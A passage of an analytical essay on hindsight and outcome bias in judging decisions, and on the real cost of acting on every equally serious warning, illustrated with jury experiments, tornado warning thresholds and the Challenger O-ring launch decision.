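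Some people object to weighing costs at all. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2001), a sample of almost 500 citizens misapplied the rules of negligence, and their errors were particularly large when the probability was low and the possible loss was high. They also penalised companies for having analysed what a reduction in risk would cost, which judges were less prone to do. A juror who thinks a company should never have made that calculation is making a moral objection, and might hold it even while knowing exactly what every precaution would cost.

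### Risk, blame and punishment

After a real accident, people may judge a decision more harshly both because the harm now seems to have been more likely (hindsight bias) and simply because it happened (outcome bias). Baron and Hershey demonstrated outcome bias with the heart operation that killed 8% of patients.

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) report ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants in total. Their main story is about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection before, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending, the water stays low all season. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses, injures several workers and kills one of them and his two children.

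In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending. Those who read about the flood judged it to have been more likely and thought Ms. Russel had been less justified in expecting no flood. They also rated her as more negligent, reckless, blameworthy and deserving of punishment. Kneer and Skoczeń then tried several ways of reducing these differences. In one experiment, people estimated the risk before they read the ending. In another, people read the ending and then read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The table gives the gap between the flood and no-flood groups in standard deviations (d).

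| Rating | Ending only | Own estimate of the risk first | Expert said 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood was objectively likely | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Lacked good reasons to expect no flood | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Reckless | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Negligent | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Blameworthy | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Making their own estimate first helped people only a little. With the expert's figure, the gaps in ratings of probability, recklessness and negligence were no longer significant, but the gaps in blame and punishment were. These remaining gaps look like outcome bias, since people who no longer disagreed about the risk still judged Ms. Russel differently. The gap was largest for punishment. In the first experiment, Kneer and Skoczeń estimated that about two-thirds of the flood's effect on punishment did not come from judgments of probability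 or negligence. The expert didn't persuade everyone either, as more than half of the participants in the experiment with the expert still put the objective chance above 5%.

A third remedy was to tell people about both possible endings and then say which had happened. The gaps in probability and negligence were no longer significant, and the gap in punishment fell from 1.22 to 0.44. The judge in the drawbridge experiment had also asked people to consider other outcomes, without success, but he left them to imagine the alternatives, while Kneer and Skoczeń wrote one out. Seeing the alternatives isn't a complete cure, since Fischhoff's students saw all four endings of the Gurkha war and still showed the bias.

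Kneer and Skoczeń repeated the whole set with a story about a man who speeds through a junction while testing a car, and the results were broadly the same. They did not ask anyone what the precaution in either story would cost.

### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Kamin and Rachlinski feared that courts affected by hindsight would push companies to spend more on safety than its benefits justify. A company that expects to lose in court whenever an accident happens has a reason to take precautions that looked too expensive when first considered. Firms afraid of being sued would then end up paying for the general policy.

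Peters warned lawmakers against acting on this fear too soon. Defendants also have advantages, including jurors' distrust of plaintiffs' motives, the obstacles victims face in bringing a claim, and biases that favour defendants. These may already offset the effect of hindsight, so a reform that removed only the plaintiffs' advantage could make verdicts less accurate. Real trials also involve higher stakes, fuller evidence and group deliberation. He wanted lawmakers to test even-handed changes first, such as having juries decide liability before hearing about the plaintiff's losses.

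His caution applies to the size of the effect in actual verdicts, not to the laboratory results. It also matters less outside the courts, because newspaper readers and voters who look back on a disaster have no judge to instruct them and no defence lawyer to present the other side.

### When an accident is fair evidence

Someone who thinks worse of a decision after an accident may be reasoning well. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, accepts that people make a mistake if they let an outcome change their view of what they themselves would have predicted. But when they judge the people in charge, the accident can be evidence of what those people knew, because they may have known more than outsiders do and may now be unwilling or unable to say it.

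He gives the example of a microwave oven that blows up in its owner's flat. The explosion is evidence that the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model probably also blew up more often in the manufacturer's tests. A juror who hears of the explosion should therefore become more confident that the manufacturer knew about the danger.

To show that this is sound, Sanchirico describes two urns, one with 75 red balls and 25 black and the other with the proportions reversed. A coin toss decides which urn to use. One group privately sees a ball drawn from it and put back. A second group knows only that this happened, so it should think the chance that the first group saw a red ball is 50%. Then both groups watch a second draw, and the ball is red. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, and the second group should raise its estimate that the first group had seen red to

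0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

The effect can be much stronger when the possible warnings differ more. Suppose that a company's engineers had seen either strong signs of danger, which meant a 30% risk of an accident, or weak signs, which meant a 2% risk. An outsider thinks the two equally likely, so the outsider's estimate of the risk before the event is 16%. If an accident follows, the chance that the engineers had seen strong signs becomes

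(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.15 / 0.16, or about 94%.

After the accident, the outsider's best estimate of the risk the engineers faced rises to 0.94 × 30% + 0.06 × 2%, or about 28%. If the precaution was worth buying at any risk above 20%, the outsider should think before the accident that the company could probably do without it, and after the accident that the company was probably negligent. Both judgments are correct given what the outsider knows at the time.

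The size of this legitimate shift depends on how much the insiders might have known. If an outsider's average estimate of the risk is m, and the risks that the insiders might have seen vary around that average with variance v, then the best estimate after an accident is

m + v / m.

In the example, m is 0.16 and v is 0.14 squared, or 0.0196, which again gives 28%. If the outsider already knows everything the insiders knew, v is zero and learning of the accident should not change the outsider's estimate.

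Even a modest suspicion that the city knew more about the risk than participants did could explain the drawbridge verdicts. Suppose a participant puts the risk of a flood at 7%, the average among those at the hearing who refused to hire an operator, but suspects that the city had private reasons to think it was either 12% or 2%, with equal probability. After a flood, the participant's best estimate of the risk the city had faced rises to 10.6%, just over the threshold. This participant would refuse the operator at the hearing and hold the city liable at the trial without being biased.

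Baron and Hershey had recognised the problem. In a 1992 passage that Sanchirico quotes, they wrote that when the decision maker knows more than the person judging, the outcome "can be a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality". They had tried to rule out this possibility in their 1988 experiments by telling participants the risks. Sanchirico doubts they fully succeeded, because participants could imagine that the surgeon had examined this particular patient and knew something that the 8% figure did not reflect.

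The replication by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues offers some evidence on whether people use outcomes to judge a physician's hidden expertise. If they do, the gap between ratings after a success and after a failure should be smaller when the patient made the decision than when the physician did, and it was. Most of the gap remained, however, even though the patient had no medical training. Patients may still know things about their own health that a statistic doesn't capture.

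### How much of the shift can it explain?

It can't explain Fischhoff's results, because nobody in his experiments had secret information for the students to infer.

The drawbridge experiment doesn't rule out the explanation. Kamin and Rachlinski gave all participants the same testimony, but Sanchirico notes that the city had built the bridge and run it for several months, so participants could reasonably suppose that it knew more about what might get caught underneath than the witnesses mentioned. He also finds the instructions unclear about whether jurors should judge the city by what it believed or by what they would have believed in its place.

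Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the effect is an error because it nearly disappears when people compare the two outcomes. They showed 84 people both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. About 80% gave the two farmers flood probabilities within five points of each other on a 100-point scale. Kneer and Skoczeń reason that people would have rated the farmers differently if they believed that outcomes should affect such judgments.

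This argument is weaker than it looks. A reader who sees two descriptions that differ only in their endings has reason to think both farmers had the same information, so the flood leaves nothing to infer. The same reader could rate that pair equally and still reasonably suspect, after reading about a single flooded farm, that the farmer had warnings the description left out. The experiment with the expert witness has a similar limitation, because v becomes zero when the expert fixes the risk at 5%. The gap in probability should then close whether it came from bias or from fair inference.

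The flood story is better evidence for a bias because its flood ending says that nobody had seen the downpour coming, which makes it hard to suppose that Ms. Russel was hiding a warning. Even so, people who read that ending were much less willing than those who read the other one to grant that she had had good reasons to expect no flood (a gap of 0.78 standard deviations). Part of that gap may come from the other ending's mention that the water was low all season. Ms. Russel could have seen that for herself, and it would have been a good reason not to worry.

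Fair inference could therefore explain some of the harsher verdicts on other people's decisions, but these experiments don't show how much. Sanchirico proposed running his urn experiment with real participants, because the correct answer is known exactly and any excess over it would be bias. He also pointed out that people might allow too little for what insiders knew. Hindsight bias would then partly offset that error, and removing the bias could make their judgments worse.

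His argument also bears on the economic half of Yudkowsky's claim, which assumes that the fatal warning looked no worse than the others. Suppose the railway's inspectors had privately thought that ten of the 400 cracks were much more dangerous than the rest. They gave each of the ten an 8% chance of causing a collapse and expected a total of 0.2 collapses among the other 390, so the average is still one in 400. If a single bridge falls, there is about an 80% chance that it was one of the ten. Strengthening those ten would have cost $1 million, compared with $40 million for all 400, and would have been well worth it, since each had an expected loss of $1.6 million. A critic who suspects that the inspectors knew which bridges were worst may therefore be right that prevention was affordable, though only the inspectors' notes from before the collapse could settle it.

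## What does it cost to act on every warning that looks equally serious?

If the inspectors could not tell the 400 cracks apart, the railway had to buy 400 repairs to prevent one collapse. The same reasoning applies to any group of similar warnings. Suppose that acting on a warning costs c, that a share q of the warnings would end in disaster if nobody acted (the base rate), and that the precaution works with probability e. An organisation that acts on N such warnings spends N × c and prevents, on average, N × q × e disasters. Each disaster prevented therefore costs

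c / (q × e).

A critic who looks back at one disaster counts only the cost of one fix, c, and so understates the cost of prevention by a factor of 1/(q × e). With a base rate (q) of one in 400 and repairs that always work (e = 1), the railway's factor is 400. If one repair in five failed to save a doomed bridge, the factor would be 500, and each collapse prevented would cost $50 million instead of $40 million.

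The precaution is worth buying when c / (q × e) is less than L, the loss from the disaster. Multiplying both sides by q × e gives c < q × e × L, which is the Hand formula adjusted for the chance that the precaution fails.

### Dearer than it looks, but sometimes still worth buying

In the drawbridge experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski set the price of a winter operator at $100,000 a year. If the operator always raised the bridge in time and the yearly chance of a flood were 1%, the city would pay for an average of 100 winters, or $10 million, for each flood it prevented. The owner of the flooded bakery would probably consider only the $100,000 for one winter.

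Spending $10 million to prevent a flood that does $1 million of damage is wasteful. In the story, the water reached only the bakery and a city park. If a hospital and a power station had stood there instead, and the flood would have done $100 million of damage, hiring the operator would have been a bargain. The baker underestimates the cost of prevention a hundredfold in both cases, so the size of that mistake doesn't determine whether the city should have hired anyone.

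The participants' average estimates put the operator much closer to the break-even point. At the 9% average from the hearing, preventing each flood would cost $1.1 million, slightly more than the damage, and at the 13% average from the trials, it would cost about $770,000.

Meteorologists make the same comparison using the cost-loss ratio, the cost of protecting against bad weather divided by the loss it would cause. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson explains that people should protect themselves whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds this ratio. He lists ratios from studies of real decisions, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its lorries when the chance of ice is one in seven, even though six of every seven such trips will be unnecessary.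 It therefore pays for seven trips to prevent one icy road, although afterwards the prevention seems to have cost only one.

Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each spend an hour running up the hill, and their time is worth $10 an hour, each cry costs them $60. The three sheep they could save are worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his cries could be false without the villagers having reason to complain, but in the fable they stop coming after two or three false alarms.

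### Strict and lax thresholds

So far the warnings have all looked equally serious, but real ones range from faint to alarming, and someone has to decide how alarming a warning must be before anyone acts. Signal detection theory describes that decision mathematically. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains it using two overlapping curves. One curve shows the strength of the evidence when the danger is real, and the other shows it when there is no danger. The decision-maker picks a threshold and acts on every warning above it.

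Real dangers and harmless cases can look equally serious, so any reasonable threshold for acting will miss some dangers and set off some false alarms. Without better evidence, missing fewer disasters means accepting more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common real dangers are, how bad each kind of error is, and how well the evidence separates real dangers from harmless cases.

American forecasters made this trade-off with tornado warnings. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found that forecasters gave advance warning of about 70% of tornadoes in 2011 but only about 50% from 2013 to 2016. Forecasters seem to have started demanding stronger evidence, probably in response to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one in Joplin, Missouri. They also cut the usual length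 of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes, which contributed to the fall. Their forecasts had not become less skilful. Afterwards, a smaller share of their warnings were false, and the additional tornadoes they missed were mostly weak.

The table simplifies this to 1,000 threatening storms, 100 of which produce tornadoes. That one-in-ten share comes from Brooks and Correia, who call it arbitrary but think the true share is unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 20%. The averages of the two curves are 1.2 standard deviations apart, within the range Brooks and Correia give for 2008 to 2011. The strict and lax thresholds match the real detection rates of about 50% and 70%.

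| Threshold | Warnings | Tornadoes with a warning | Tornadoes missed | False alarms | Warnings per tornado detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 154 | 50 | 50 | 104 | 3.1 |
| Lax | 295 | 70 | 30 | 225 | 4.2 |
| Very lax | 700 | 95 | 5 | 605 | 7.4 |

The averages in the last column don't show how quickly the number of warnings needed to detect one more tornado rises as the threshold loosens. Moving from the strict threshold to the lax one takes 141 more warnings to detect 20 more tornadoes, or about seven per additional tornado. Moving from lax to very lax takes another 405 warnings to detect 25 more, or about 16 per additional tornado. If a warning costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm when a tornado comes, the lax threshold is the best of the three, but if it prevents $20 million, the very lax threshold is best. Brooks and Correia knew of no study that had estimated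 such costs, so it remains unclear whether the stricter policy did more good than harm.

Requiring forecasters never to miss a tornado would cost much more still. With these curves, they could do it only by issuing a warning for every storm. That can be sensible when the possible loss is large enough. In Richardson's example, a five-day rain forecast was worthless to people with a cost-loss ratio below 0.2, because they did better by protecting themselves every day.

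Forecasters can reduce both kinds of error only with better evidence, which moves the curves apart. If the distance between them grew from 1.2 to 2 standard deviations, forecasters could detect the same 70 tornadoes with 63 false alarms instead of 225. A similar improvement happened in the early 1990s, probably because of a new network of weather radars. From 1986 to the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from about a quarter to about two-thirds, while the share of warnings that were false fell slightly. Part of that rise came from a lower threshold for issuing warnings in the late 1990s, but Brooks and Correia also find that forecasters got better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones.

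### Checking before repairing

An organisation can also improve its evidence by checking each warning before paying for a full response. Let s be the cost of a check, h the share of real dangers that it flags (its sensitivity) and f the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake (its false alarm rate). Richardson uses the same two rates to calculate the average expense of acting on a forecast. Adding the cost of the check and dividing by the number of disasters prevented gives a cost per disaster prevented of

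(s + c × [q × h + (1 − q) × f]) / (q × h × e).

The part in square brackets is the share of warnings that lead to a repair.

The $1,000 scan in the earlier railway example was extremely accurate, which kept the cost of preventing the collapse to $1.4 million. A more ordinary scan might flag 80% of doomed bridges and 10% of sound ones. Each collapse prevented would then cost $5.6 million, still well below both the $40 million for repairing everything and the $20 million loss from a collapse. But if the scan flagged half of the sound bridges, each collapse prevented would cost $25.5 million, which is more than the loss it avoided.

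When disasters are rare, nearly all the repairs go to things that would have been fine, so a low false alarm rate is especially valuable. Halving the ordinary scan's false alarm rate to 5% would cut the cost per collapse prevented to $3.1 million. Making the scan catch every bridge that would collapse, with the false alarm rate still at 10%, would cut it only to $4.5 million.

A scan can also turn a sensible policy into a wasteful one. If a collapse would cost $100 million, repairing all 400 bridges for $40 million is worthwhile when nobody can tell them apart. With the ordinary scan, the railway would repair about 41. Repairing the other 359 as well would cost $36 million and prevent a fifth of a collapse on average, or about $180 million per collapse prevented. The railway should therefore leave those 359 alone, even though they will include one in five of the doomed bridges. If one of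 them falls, reporters will find that the railway knew about the crack, scanned the bridge and chose not to repair it.

### One precaution for several hazards

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when each warning needs its own response. A precaution that protects against several rare hazards costs roughly

c / (q₁ × e₁ + q₂ × e₂ + …)

per disaster prevented, where each hazard has its own probability and its own chance that the precaution works.

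The bridge operator is a precaution of this kind, because raising the bridge frees ice, debris and loose boats. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood is 0.4% from ice, 0.3% from debris and 0.3% from boats. An operator then costs $33 million per flood prevented if you count only boats, but $10 million if you count all three causes. In Kamin and Rachlinski's story, the city's disaster commission also listed car accidents and boat collisions among the dangers of the new bridge. If the operator could prevent some of those too, the city would get more for the same wages.

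A reader of Yudkowsky's post used its argument to defend Marie Curie after a friend called her foolish for exposing herself to radiation. The reader replied that Curie didn't know about this danger, so she would have had to defend herself against all possible unknown dangers, which would have taken too many resources to be practical. That is true only if each unknown danger needs a separate defence. Keeping samples in closed containers and handling them with tongs would have given her some protection against poisons, burns and radiation, whether or not she knew which of them to fear.

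### Budgets, delay and ignored alarms

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe it faces, even if averting each one would be worth the cost. For example, ten precautions might each cost 12% of national income and be worth 15% of it, but no country could afford all ten, which would cost 120% of its income.

Bridge repairs cost far less, but the railway's budget is limited too. With $5 million to spend this year, it can strengthen 50 of the 400 bridges. Unless it can rank the cracks, there is a seven in eight chance that the bridge that will collapse is not among the 50. After the collapse, critics will point out that the railway spent $5 million on bridges that were never going to fall. The railway may also have better uses for the money. If a collapse causes a loss of $100 million, each dollar spent on repairs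 prevents $2.50 of expected damage. If a dollar spent on better signals would prevent $5 of damage, the railway should buy the signals first, even though the repairs are also worth buying.

The cost of acting on a warning also includes what people give up to act. Duluth could have saved the operator's wages by leaving the drawbridge up all winter, but then nobody could have driven across it. If the railway has to close each bridge for 30 days and loses $20,000 of traffic a day, each repair costs $700,000 rather than $100,000, and acting on all 400 warnings costs $280 million rather than $40 million. A critic who checks only the builder's invoice will miss the lost traffic, which is most of the cost.

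False alarms can also lead people to ignore later warnings. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that more people respond when forecasters warn only of likelier events. In their simplest version, the percentage of people who respond equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning, so 30% respond if forecasters warn whenever the probability is above 30%. When protection costs almost nothing compared with the possible loss, forecasters should warn at the slightest chance of danger if everyone will respond. With the model's lower response rates, the best threshold is 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings.

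That figure depends on a hypothetical public, and Roulston and Smith say the real relationship between false alarms and people's responses is poorly understood. It also depends on forecasts giving high and low probabilities equally often. For rare events and a very impatient public, raising the threshold saves less than 5% in their model, because forecasters are seldom nearly certain that a rare event is coming. In that case, no threshold recovers much of the value the warnings would have for people who always responded.

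Ignoring alarms doesn't necessarily raise the cost of responding per disaster prevented. In the story of the boy who cried wolf, a villager who stays at home leaves the sheep unprotected but also saves an hour's work. The boy's wages stay the same, however, while the village saves fewer sheep, so each rescue costs more once his wages are included.

### Which warnings were equally serious?

All these calculations need a value for q, which people can badly overestimate or underestimate. According to a summary by Dialogue Earth, the European Environment Agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reviewed 88 supposed cases of needless regulation, which people had called unfounded scares, hoaxes or myths, and found only four false alarms. About a third of the cases showed evidence of a real risk, and in another third the question was still open. The agency suggests that some industry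 groups deliberately spread doubt about real hazards, which could help explain why so many were called unfounded.

If genuine false alarms are rarer than people think, precaution costs less per disaster prevented than they think. But we can't estimate q from the 88 cases, because they were controversies that people already remembered as false alarms. They leave out the warnings that officials dismissed without anyone noticing. The result also depends on how much evidence of harm someone requires before calling a risk real.

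To calculate q, someone first has to decide which warnings belong in the reference class, usually after the disaster, when they already know which warning turned out to matter. The testimony in the drawbridge experiment offered several possible classes. For each class, the table shows what the operator would cost per flood prevented if every case would otherwise have led to a flood.

| Cases counted | Yearly chance | Cost per flood prevented |
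|---|---|---|
| Years with dangerously high water | 5 in 60 (8.3%) | $1.2 million |
| Winters with a loose boat, according to the retired inspector | 4 or 5 in 40 (10% to 12.5%) | $800,000 to $1 million |
| Years with both, if neither makes the other more likely | 0.8% to 1.0% | $9.6 million to $12 million |
| Winters with a loose boat, according to the current inspector | 0 in 10 | No finite figure |

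Depending on the class, the same testimony therefore makes the operator look worth paying for to prevent a $1 million flood, or like a waste of money, at ten times the cost of the damage. None of the classes is clearly right. A thaw that raises the river may also tear boats loose, so years with both high water and a loose boat are probably more common than the third row suggests. High water can pass without a jam, and ice or debris can cause a jam without any boat. Ten winters without a loose boat also don't show that the chance of one is zero.

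A critic can define the class of warnings so narrowly that it contains little besides the fatal one. There may have been 400 serious cracks, but perhaps only six were on bridges more than 80 years old that carried coal trains over fast rivers. With enough such details, the warning before any disaster becomes the only member of its class, q becomes one, and prevention seems to cost no more than the single fix. Someone defending the railway can instead widen the class to include every complaint ever filed.

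Yudkowsky chose a very wide class of threats when he replied to a reader about September 11. His other examples included an unpaid officer launching a Russian missile, runaway greenhouse warming, home-made superviruses, asteroids and unfriendly artificial intelligence. These threats differ enormously in how likely they are, what they would destroy and what it would cost to act on them, and different organisations are responsible for them. An intelligence agency could have followed up every credible report of a hijacking plot without having to deal with the other threats.

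Signal detection theory suggests a less arbitrary class, made up of every warning with evidence at the time at least as strong as the evidence for the fatal one. The weaker the evidence for the fatal warning, the larger this class is. In the example with 1,000 storms, forecasters would have needed about 154 warnings to include a missed tornado if the evidence for it was just below the strict threshold, and about 700 if it was just below the very lax one.

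We have some reason to expect the warnings that precede disasters to be weak. An organisation that acts on its strong warnings prevents most of the disasters they point to, so the disasters it still suffers mainly follow weak warnings. Under the strict threshold, every missed tornado came from a storm that looked less dangerous than every storm forecasters warned about. Yudkowsky's assumption that many other warnings looked just as serious will therefore often be right about careful organisations. It will be right less often about careless ones, because they also suffer disasters after strong warnings, when few other warnings looked as serious and acting on all of them would have taken few resources.

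The railway's grade of "serious" is useful evidence because the inspectors gave it before the bridge fell, but it may be crude. If the form offered only "minor" and "serious", an inspector had to give a hairline crack the same grade as one wide enough to hold a coin, even if anyone who saw both would have known which to repair first.

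## What do Challenger, Pearl Harbor and September 11 show?

NASA graded the parts of the space shuttle about as crudely as that inspection form. A part belonged in Criticality 1 if its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and in Criticality 1R if that would happen only when its backup failed too. NASA released its lists seven weeks after Challenger broke up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA to Study 2,000 Safety-Critical Parts* (1986), NASA listed 748 parts in the first category and 1,621 in the second. NASA's rules called for backups, but its managers had waived that requirement for 617 of the 748. Most of the other 131 were large structures, such as wings, that can't have a backup. The O-ring joint that failed was one of the 748.

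The grade described only how bad a part's failure would be. A part could be in Criticality 1 even if no one had seen a sign of trouble in it, so this supports Yudkowsky less strongly than it appears to.

### How many shuttle parts looked as dangerous?

The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an outside audit of how NASA handled such parts, found that NASA formally treated them all alike, although some failures were far more likely than others. Before the accident, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred in flight on the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carries the crew. None had the catastrophic effect that NASA's worst-case analysis assumed.

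The auditors thought that giving all these parts equal attention could make the shuttle less safe, because senior managers would have less time for the most likely dangers. They compared the shuttle with a nuclear power plant, where analysts typically find several million sequences of events that could melt the reactor's core. Only 20 to 50 of those sequences contribute much to the risk, and five to ten account for 90% of it. If the shuttle was at all similar, the warnings about most of the 748 parts should not be considered as serious as the warning about the O-rings.

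But some other dangers were clearly grave. The Rogers Commission, which the president appointed to investigate the accident, described several that had played no part in it. If two of the three main engines failed in the first five or six minutes, the shuttle would have to come down in the sea, and the crew would probably die. The crew also had no way to escape from a failing booster rocket.

The remedies were expensive and heavy. In 1971, before NASA had chosen a builder for the orbiter, the aerospace company Rockwell estimated that a detachable crew cabin would cost $292 million to develop and add 14,000 pounds. By 1986, estimates of the added weight had reached 30,000 pounds. A system for cutting off the boosters' thrust in an emergency would have required another 19,600 pounds of strengthening. With all of these protections, a shuttle would have been able to carry much less cargo, perhaps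 too little to be worth flying. This is good evidence for the economic half of Yudkowsky's argument. If an engine failure had killed the crew instead, critics could have pointed to an equally long series of documents about ditching and escape.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that NASA had also learned to tolerate damage in the main engines. In his appendix to the commission's report, he described cracks in turbine blades and a gradual loosening of the standards for accepting them, much as had happened with the O-rings. But he named only a few such problems.

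### Did the O-rings stand out?

People who knew about the accident found the danger obvious. The Presidential Commission called the trend in O-ring damage "easily recognizable" in retrospect, and a NASA quality director agreed that the data "jumps off the page" once someone assembles it properly. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the commission thought managers had failed to prevent a predictable accident. All of these judgments could reflect hindsight bias, so documents from before the launch are better evidence.

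Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings in every joint to keep hot gas from escaping. The second ring was a backup. In a 1977 test, engineers discovered that pressure made the joint open slightly when it was supposed to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". The next year he wrote a memo warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to it.

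The warnings grew stronger in 1985. In January, a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then, and soot got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments. In laboratory tests afterwards, a ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Engineers then found that the first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed on an April flight, and that gas had eaten into the second. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that the problem had to be dealt with before each flight. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived the constraint for every flight up to and including Challenger's.

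On July 31, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wrote to a vice president that the same failure in a joint between segments could cause "loss of human life". He asked for a team to work on it at once. The company set one up, but in October another engineer wrote a report on the team's lack of support that began with the word "HELP!"

Few warnings are as explicit as these, and people could see before the accident that the problem was serious. But other documents were reassuring. The official who signed NASA's 1983 waiver of its backup rule for the joint thought the boosters were among the "least worrisome" things in the programme. In August 1985, company and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good second seal was "most critical", but also that it was safe to keep flying.

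In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from what they once expected because nothing terrible has followed. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After some damage occurred, engineers calculated how much a ring could survive and treated anything less as acceptable. The Presidential Commission found that at one stage they expected at most 0.090 inches of erosion and relied on a test in which a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches gone. Vaughan argued that the managers were following their rules, and that the signs that later looked clear had reached them as a series of mixed, weak or routine signals.

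Vaughan's account supports the psychological half of Yudkowsky's argument, but she explains the failure differently. She says managers had closely examined the part that failed many times and had grown more comfortable with it each time. Better warnings would have been the remedy if managers had instead been overwhelmed by 748 equally frightening parts.

### The evening before the launch

On January 27, 1986, the forecast was 26°F for the planned launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and in a telephone conference that evening the company recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately and then approved the launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. According to the Presidential Commission, the more senior officials who made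 the final decision never heard about the recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition.

The engineers could not say how large the risk was. Vice's *How Challenger Exploded, and Other Mistakes Were Made* recounts that when Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern, he answered that he didn't have the data. Flight records did contain useful data, but the managers who compared damage with temperature that night looked only at flights with damaged rings. Those had launched at between 53°F and 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. Including the undamaged flights suggests that it did. The figures below are for the joints between segments, and the last column allows for another possible cause of damage. From early 1984, technicians tested the seals at a higher air pressure, which could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings.

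| Joint temperature at launch | All 24 earlier flights | The 15 flights after the test pressure rose |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 of 4 had damage | 4 of 4 had damage |
| 66°F or above | 3 of 20 had damage | 2 of 11 had damage |

One of the 20 warm flights shouldn't count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the other 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage is about one in 250. Among the 15 flights after the pressure rose, the chance is one in 91. The higher pressure therefore can't easily explain the pattern. (By this count, six of those 15 flights had damage, although the Presidential Commission wrote that more than half did.)

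Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts for hiding the pattern. Boisjoly and the ethicist Wade Robison replied that Tufte put too much of the blame on the engineers, who had been raising the problem for months. The dispute matters because the evidence behind a warning can be strong without looking strong to the person who has to act on it. Anyone reconstructing what NASA "knew" has to choose between judging the warning by the evidence and judging it by how it looked to the people making the decision.

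In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk using only data from before the accident. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and about 2% at 60°F. No shuttle had flown with joints below 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F required a bold extrapolation. The statisticians also knew which part to study and which variable to test. Nobody choosing among 748 parts could have known that, but the engineers on the telephone had already picked out both.

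### A short delay or a new design?

The recommendation that evening was to wait, which would have been cheap. NASA had already accepted the cost of a similar delay when it postponed the launch on the 27th because of crosswinds. Replacing Challenger with a new orbiter, Endeavour, later cost about $1.7 billion. If waiting for 60°F would have cut the chance of disaster from 13% to 2%, the delay was worth up to 11% of $1.7 billion, or $187 million, before counting the lives of seven people. A delay of a few days would have cost far less than that.

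Mulloy treated the recommendation as a rule for the whole winter and objected to the delays it would cause. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" he asked, in the version Vice gives. But the rule would have delayed none of the 24 earlier flights, because none had launched with joints below 53°F. Even a stricter minimum of 65°F would have delayed only four.

A second warning came from Rockwell, which had built the orbiter and was worried that ice on the launch pad made it unsafe to launch that morning. Waiting for a warm afternoon would have dealt with both problems.

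The contractor's advice not to launch its own product was a much stronger signal of danger than a routine waiver. The National Research Council found that NASA waived an average of two of its own launch criteria per launch, and the shuttle would hardly have flown if every such waiver had led to a delay. Boisjoly testified that NASA normally expected engineers to prove a launch was safe, but that evening they had to prove it was unsafe.

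Removing the fault itself was a much larger job. By the end of August 1985, Thiokol had 43 ideas for redesigning the joints between segments and 20 for the nozzle joints. One of its supervisors warned that some long-term solutions would take several years, and suggested thicker shims and larger O-rings in the meantime. After the accident, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months, until September 29, 1988. It also made many other changes in that time, so the joint doesn't account for the whole delay. But if NASA had stopped flying whenever a part had a similar history of damage, it might have grounded the shuttles for much of the 1980s.

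Challenger therefore supports Yudkowsky's argument if the precaution is redesigning every dangerous part, but not if it is postponing a launch in record cold. The warning had also become stronger. In 1977 the joint was one design worry among many, but by the evening of January 27, 1986, it was the basis for an objection to a specific launch, and postponing that launch was an inexpensive remedy. Yudkowsky compares "just fixing the O-Rings" with a costly general policy and leaves out the option of postponing.

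### Pearl Harbor

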